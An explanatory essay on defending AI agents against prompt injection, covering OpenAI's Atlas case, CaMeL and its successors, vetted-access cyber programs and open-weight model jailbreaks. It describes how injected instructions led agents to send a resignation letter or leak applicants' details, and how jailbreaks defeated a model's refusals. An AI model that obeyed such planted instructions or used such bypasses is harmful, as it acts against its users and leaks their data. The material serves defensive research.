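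OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent in the company's web browser. A model that OpenAI had trained to search for such attacks wrote an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained the agent to resist the new attacks, but it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. As with jailbreaks, the company aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

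### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for database commands. A careless website might build a command by pasting in whatever name a visitor types, so a visitor who types SQL instead can make the database run it. A parameterized query prevents this. The website sends the command with a blank in it and the name separately, and the database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, never as a command.

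In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against expecting a similar fix for language models. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers could enforce the separation. A language model makes no such distinction because it only predicts the next token. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because an attacker can trick it into using powers the attacker lacks. An organization that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the task without a language model.

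SQL injection attacks began in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. They became rare only after about a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of attacks as companies add language models to most of their software.

This argument is convincing about the model, but an agent also includes ordinary software that sends emails and moves files. That software can separate instructions from data even if the model can't. David C therefore recommends safeguards that restrict the system's actions without relying on a language model, and cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on the approach.

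### A plan written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL builds on a proposal by Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, to divide the work between two models. It adds an interpreter, a conventional program that carries out the plan:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but none of the outside material. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted version of the language Python.
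2. The interpreter runs the program. When a step requires someone to read an email or a file, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, which has no tools. This model can only return a value, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to see it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

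Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and explains that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The program looks roughly like this:

| Step | What the interpreter records |
|---|---|
| Find the latest meeting notes | The notes may contain an attacker's text |
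| Have the second model extract the document's name | The name came from the notes |
| Have the second model extract Bob's address | The address came from the notes |
| Fetch the document | Who may read the document |
| Send the document to the address | Nothing yet: the policy check comes first |

Suppose an attacker adds an instruction to the notes telling the agent to delete the user's files. The planning model never reads the notes, so the program contains no step that deletes anything. The instruction may deceive the second model, but that model has no tool to carry it out.

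A subtler attacker leaves the plan unchanged but replaces Bob's address with their own. In Willison's original design, the agent would send the document to the attacker. In CaMeL, the policy might allow the agent to send a document only to people who already have permission to read it. The attacker doesn't, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

The check doesn't depend on how cleverly the attacker worded the notes. But if Bob isn't on the list of readers either, the user is also asked to approve an honest message. Someone has to write these policies and keep them up to date, and people who are asked too often start approving everything. CaMeL's designers acknowledge both problems and say they have not fully solved prompt injection.

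### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee, control-flow integrity, is that outside text can't add a step to the program. Such text can still affect which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows, for instance when the user has asked the agent to book a hotel only if its rating is above 4. The policies limit which values each tool may receive.

Neither protection ensures that a value is true. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. CaMeL would stop the hidden text from making the agent email the other applicants' CVs to a stranger, but the text could still cause the second model to return a high score, which the program would use as planned.

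The guarantee also depends on correct software. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a customer's bank balance is low. If the variable stays the same, anyone who sees it can tell that the balance isn't low. But CaMeL doesn't label the variable as secret, because the step that would have changed it never ran. In other cases, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made CaMeL treat it as trusted. These are familiar programming errors that engineers can fix permanently, which they can rarely do with a weakness in a model.

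### Few attacks succeed, but many tasks fail

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarizes CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo's office tasks as nearly no successful attacks and comparable performance on ordinary tasks. Later tests by other researchers confirm the security but show a much higher cost. The designers of AutoDojo ran five models on 57 AgentDojo tasks, using both the standard fixed attack and one that adapted to the defense over six rounds. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did better:

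| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 22.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the fixed one on four of the five models, and only slightly better on Claude Haiku 4.5. This is to be expected of a defense that doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. All the successful attacks came from the travel tasks. Some may not be real failures of the defense, because Garby and colleagues report that AgentDojo can count an attack as successful when an agent merely quotes a hotel review containing the attacker's text.

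On average, CaMeL cut the share of tasks completed by about half. One reason is that the planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any, so it must guess the format if the tool's documentation doesn't describe it. The policies also block actions that users want. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the payment details have to come from the file, but a strict policy won't let untrusted text determine where money goes. When Garby and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with its policies off but only 18 with them on.

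In those banking tests, the policies stopped few attacks that the fixed plan hadn't already stopped. With the policies off, only one of 240 completed attack runs on GPT-5.2 succeeded. However, most of AgentDojo's banking attacks need a step that the plan would never contain. Attackers who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on changing values instead, so the policies would probably matter more against them.

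A fixed plan works worst when the user doesn't know in advance what needs doing. On AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks, *ActGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks while under attack, compared with 35% for the same model with no defense. In Garby and colleagues' tests, one banking task asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planning model sometimes wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file contained. With the policies off, an attacker could then control the agent's actions through the file, which CaMeL is meant to prevent.

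CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that it took an average of 165 seconds per AgentDojo task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 11 seconds for an undefended agent, and used more than ten times as many input tokens.

### Getting the lost tasks back

Several successors from 2026 try to keep CaMeL's guarantees with fewer drawbacks. Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that first rehearses its plan in a simulated bank, where it can correct mistakes without reading anything an attacker may have written. The planning model can also approve particular uses of outside data in advance, such as taking payment details from a named file. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

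Randori's interpreter comes with computer-checked proofs that secret values can't influence public outputs, apart from what an attacker might learn from whether a program finishes. But the proofs don't show that the planning model's approvals are wise. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't prevent this, because the user chose to trust the file. Randori did block the attack when it could not approve data in advance, but refusing all such payments would also stop honest users from paying bills this way.

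*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) lets the agent plan as it goes but removes its direct access to tools that affect the outside world. The agent proposes an action, a policy program approves that exact request, and a separate program carries it out. If the agent changes the recipient after the approval, the request fails. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, this reduced attack success from 31.5% to 0.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. Ma and Schmid don't promise that every action the policy allows is what the user wanted.

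A plan written as a program can also be checked before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team whose rules require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. Its checker examines every path through the plan and rejects the plan if any path skips the approval. It then shows the planning model the faulty path so that the model can repair the plan. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it reached the disconnection step, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation.

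Better models may recover some of the lost tasks as well. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### Where the separation breaks down

Companies increasingly use several agents together, and protecting each one with CaMeL isn't enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent safely handled the instruction as data, but pasted the summary containing it into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from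 its user, obeyed the hidden instruction and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

Their solution works much like a parameterized query. One agent sends another a fixed instruction and passes any outside data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model can't see. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new channel. The proof that outside data can't enter the instructions matters more than the drop from 0.2% to zero, because the attacks were fixed and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defense.

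Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen to decide what to do next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose planning model prepares for many possible screens in advance. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

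It was also vulnerable to an attack that follows the plan exactly. Many plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the model that reads the screen directs the click to the attacker's website. A policy is of little use against this because a click at a certain point on the screen might close a window or delete a file, which makes a rule about clicks much harder to write than a rule about sending email. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that a simplified version of CaMeL gave no measurable protection to agents that type commands into a computer's operating system, though that result may not apply to the full system.

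Atlas, OpenAI's browser, uses simpler restrictions. Users can run its agent without access to the accounts they are logged in to, which limits the damage even when the model is completely deceived. The agent is supposed to ask before it buys something or sends an email, but this helps only if it does ask and the user reads the question carefully. OpenAI also advises users to give narrow instructions.

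### The part of the jailbreak problem that design could settle

CaMeL protects users from third parties, so it trusts the user's own request. If a user asks for instructions for making a weapon, the planning model can write a program that produces and displays them. The program passes every check because no outside text has interfered and no data has gone to the wrong person. The answer itself is harmful, and the only way to prevent that harm is to decide whether the model should give it, for which developers still need refusal training and filters.

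The same approach could settle the problem of jailbreaks meant to make an agent misuse someone else's system. Suppose a customer persuades an airline's chatbot to promise a refund that the airline doesn't owe. If ordinary software checks each refund against the booking before paying, the customer gets no money. David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from someone should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, customers who jailbreak a company's agent gain no access to accounts, files or money that they couldn't already reach. The software that enforces the rule may have bugs, but engineers can fix them, as they did with SQL injection, without anticipating every possible wording of an attack.

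Limiting what an agent can do prevents only some hacking. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can block it from connecting to outside networks, so a jailbroken agent can't break into anything from there. But a user can copy attack code out of the conversation and run it on a computer the company doesn't control. The developer therefore still has to decide what attack code the model may provide and to whom, as it does with dangerous information about biology.

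## Vetted users and open-weight models: who can reach the capability

A security tester hired to break into a hospital's network and a criminal who wants to hold the hospital to ransom may ask an AI model for the same attack code. As Anthropic explains in describing Fable 5's safeguards, the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A filter can't reliably learn either from the request. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to reserve their least restricted hacking help for customers they had checked. But these checks work only while the company controls the model, and anyone can download an open-weight model that is a few months behind the companies' own.

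### From a short list to an application form

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use the model to find flaws in important software. More than 40 other organizations got access. By June the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Mythos 5, which followed that month, also went only to a small vetted group.

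Glasswing had about 200 members, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations to need such tools to defend themselves. So in October it expanded a second program, which it describes in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Security professionals on paid plans can apply for one of three levels of access, and Glasswing's members are moving into one of those levels. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar program for life scientists.

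OpenAI took applications from the start. Its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI later added higher access levels for people who could show they worked in security. Since August it has offered two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

### What approval unlocks

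Daybreak Blue removes the hacking filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's refusal training in place. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each arrangement completed requests for advanced hacking work, such as combining several flaws into one attack:

| Access | Model | Requests completed |
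|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol with filters | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without filters | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on ordinary requests because the model still refused them. But Sol's refusal training is much weaker against jailbreaks, and a dishonest Blue user would have one fewer layer to beat than a member of the public.

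The restricted models are not much more capable than the public ones. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on some exploit-writing tests, but Sol did better on a harder one under its standard limits. Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. The main benefit of being vetted is fewer safeguards, so a universal jailbreak of the public model could give an attacker most of what the companies reserve for vetted users.

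Access control therefore lets a company make its filters stricter, though it doesn't replace them. If professionals have another way to get help, the company can refuse nearly all exploit development requests from the public without stopping legitimate work altogether. This eases the tradeoff between catching attacks and blocking harmless requests, at least for people who pass the checks.

### Checking the person and watching the account

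Individuals who apply to OpenAI for trusted cyber access must show government identification and pass the kind of checks banks run on new customers, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. They also need a hardware security key, a small device that proves at login that it holds a secret number. Nobody can copy the number off the device, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. Organizations go through a separate process and sign legal terms. To use *GPT-6 Cyber*, a restricted model OpenAI released in November, they need separate approval and must connect from approved network addresses.

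Monitoring continues after approval. OpenAI still blocks some requests from approved users, and it withdraws access from individuals who stop meeting the security requirements. Anthropic's policy of storing customers' data for 30 days also applies to Mythos models by default.

Bans also work better on verified accounts. Someone banned from an ordinary account may be able to return with a new email address, but a banned Daybreak user has to find another person or company that can pass the checks. Websites gained the same advantage when they moved from CAPTCHA puzzles to phone numbers and certified devices. But they also found that a person who passes an identity check can work for someone who would have failed it.

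### How well do the checks work?

There is little public evidence on how often attackers get hold of vetted accounts. OpenAI's August announcement gives no figures on the theft, resale or misuse of approved accounts. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, only hints that access to Mythos has gone beyond the selected companies.

In one publicly known failure, OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users and told them to apply again. OpenAI doesn't say on its help page whether the error had let in people who should have been rejected.

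Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges. If the accusation is true, a well-resourced organization can heavily use a service against its owner's wishes, but this isn't evidence that anyone got through the stricter checks on vetted users.

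The risk also grows with the number of approved customers. Suppose, for illustration, that each one has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing its access or losing control of it. A program with 200 customers would have about a 2% chance of at least one such case in a year, while a program with 200,000 would have about 20 cases a year. This is a good reason to have several tiers of access, with the fewest customers in the tier with the most dangerous capabilities.

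Companies can also look for attackers in their general traffic. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in November that grouping related queries helps stop existing automated attacks, but that attackers can adapt.

### The people left out

Identity checks and stored conversations reduce privacy. Security teams have particular reason to worry because their conversations may describe unfixed flaws, which would make the stored records valuable to a thief. Anthropic plans a system that would run its monitoring on data kept in the customer's own infrastructure.

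Some honest people can't get access. OpenAI's program isn't available in every region or to anyone under 18. Its support staff can't overturn a rejection or explain the checks behind it. An independent researcher without an employer to vouch for them may therefore have no way to correct a mistaken rejection, while a criminal can use another model.

OpenAI objects to very short lists of approved partners. Its cybersecurity action plan argues that attackers will not wait and that the best way to reduce the risk is to equip trusted defenders faster. OpenAI sells access, so it benefits if more people qualify, but its argument fits Anthropic's estimate of how many organizations need help. Both companies also subsidize defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to access, training and support for defenders of essential services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity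 capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

These programs let a few companies decide who counts as a defender, and governments can overrule them. The June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 excluded people by nationality, regardless of their work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security industry. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, but said that this kind of government control should not become the long-term default.

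Biology raises the same issues. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching the checks on users to the risk of each tool and publishing the criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user. Published criteria would at least give rejected applicants a basis for contesting the decision. But many biological tools are open-weight models, and their developers can't check who uses a copy.

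### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters, and nobody can ban them. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose, and a few hundred steps are often enough to remove its refusal training. People also have good reasons to want these models, since they can keep their data private, adapt the model to a particular task and rely on a version that no company can withdraw.

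An attacker may not even need to alter the model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time. The model refused every direct request for help with hacking, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But three kinds of jailbreak succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every field, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

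The easiest of the three jailbreaks took about 15 minutes. Someone had published it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on the new model. The hardest took two and a half hours. Struppek and colleagues attacked the model through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could still add protections, which it can't do for downloaded copies.

### Four to seven months behind

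Open-weight models would matter less here if they were far less capable than closed models, which run only on servers the developer controls. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the two in two ways. The first gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, at four levels of difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. The second included a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert.

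| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The last row suggests this range describes the best open-weight model on each test, not every strong one. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. Its simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

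Safeguards barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

### How much time a strong safeguard buys

Let J be the number of months before attackers can reliably get past a closed model's safeguards, and L the number of months before an open-weight model can do the same harmful task. The safeguards then delay attackers by

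time bought = min(J, L)

If L is five months, safeguards that hold for two months delay access to the capability by two months, but safeguards that hold for five years delay it by only five months. Making the closed model harder to jailbreak beyond that point doesn't delay access to that capability any further. The price of hiring people to solve CAPTCHAs limited the protection CAPTCHAs could provide in the same way.

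Once an open-weight model can do the task, the earlier rule for when an attack is worthwhile favors the attacker much more. The cost of finding a jailbreak, F, falls to almost nothing, and the number of uses, N, no longer depends on how soon a company patches the weakness or bans the account.

The safeguards are still useful because closed models keep improving. At any time, the safeguards protect roughly the latest four to seven months of progress. The essay on hoarded jailbreaks assumes that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.3 months. At that rate, closed models could handle tasks about two to three times as long as open-weight models can. The most dangerous abilities are likely to be among those that only closed models have.

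The lag may also vary. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards.

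An early test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) suggested that this jump would be harder to match. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2 and helped with attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

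The Decoder also suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, may explain the gap. If some open-weight models catch up this way, a closed model that refuses hacking requests gives them few hacking answers to learn from. Its safeguards might then increase L as well as J.

Whether a few months is enough depends on how quickly defenders can use that time. Anthropic says its models find so many flaws that checking, reporting and fixing them is now the slow part. Large software companies can fix a serious flaw within weeks, but many of their customers take far longer to install the fix, as did the owners of the iPhones that the Coruna kit attacked.

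### Leaving the dangerous material out

Fine-tuning removes refusals so easily because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. Developers of open-weight models can try to keep a model from learning dangerous subjects by filtering material about them out of the data before pretraining, the main stage of training. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing subject.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training models on data filtered to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but had little of the dangerous knowledge. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens. The University of Oxford compares this to training on up to 25,000 scientific papers, and says the method was more than ten times as effective as earlier ones at resisting such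 training.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker can undo it for very little money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the longest of these fine-tuning runs takes about ten hours on one advanced chip, or $50 at $5 an hour. The attacker also needs a suitable set of papers and the skill to train a model, which for many people would be larger obstacles than the price.

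Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested models trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to predict hidden amino acids in the chain. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without virus proteins in the training data.

Filtering mainly weakened the models on viral proteins, and it had more effect on larger models. One test compared the models' predictions of how mutations change a protein with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. Retroviruses accounted for most of the loss on viral proteins, while the family that includes influenza showed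 almost none.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins it had removed. This restored nearly all the lost ability, although performance on other proteins fell slightly. It cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training that model from scratch took about 5,700 × 10¹⁸ operations. Restoring the ability took at most 24 × 10¹⁸, less than 0.5% as many.

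Recovery cost more for larger models, so it could cost even more for the leading open-weight language models, which are far larger than those in either study. The tests also measured only prediction, and making a working virus requires much more. Still, the result fits the view in GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. Fine-tuning a biological model has traditionally taken time and skill, and AI agents that write code could reduce the need for both.

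Filtering training data is also less promising against hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. A model trained without any text about attacks could still read programs and find mistakes in them. Removing the programming text as well would leave a model that few people would want to use.

A newer method could link training to access control. Developers train a model so that its dangerous knowledge collects in a small group of parameters, which they can delete before release. They could then release the reduced model to the public and let vetted users use the complete one on the company's servers. A jailbreak of the public model would then unlock less, which is not true of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The method would still have to pass the test that data filtering failed, in which an attacker with a copy of the model spends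 $80 teaching it what the developer left out.
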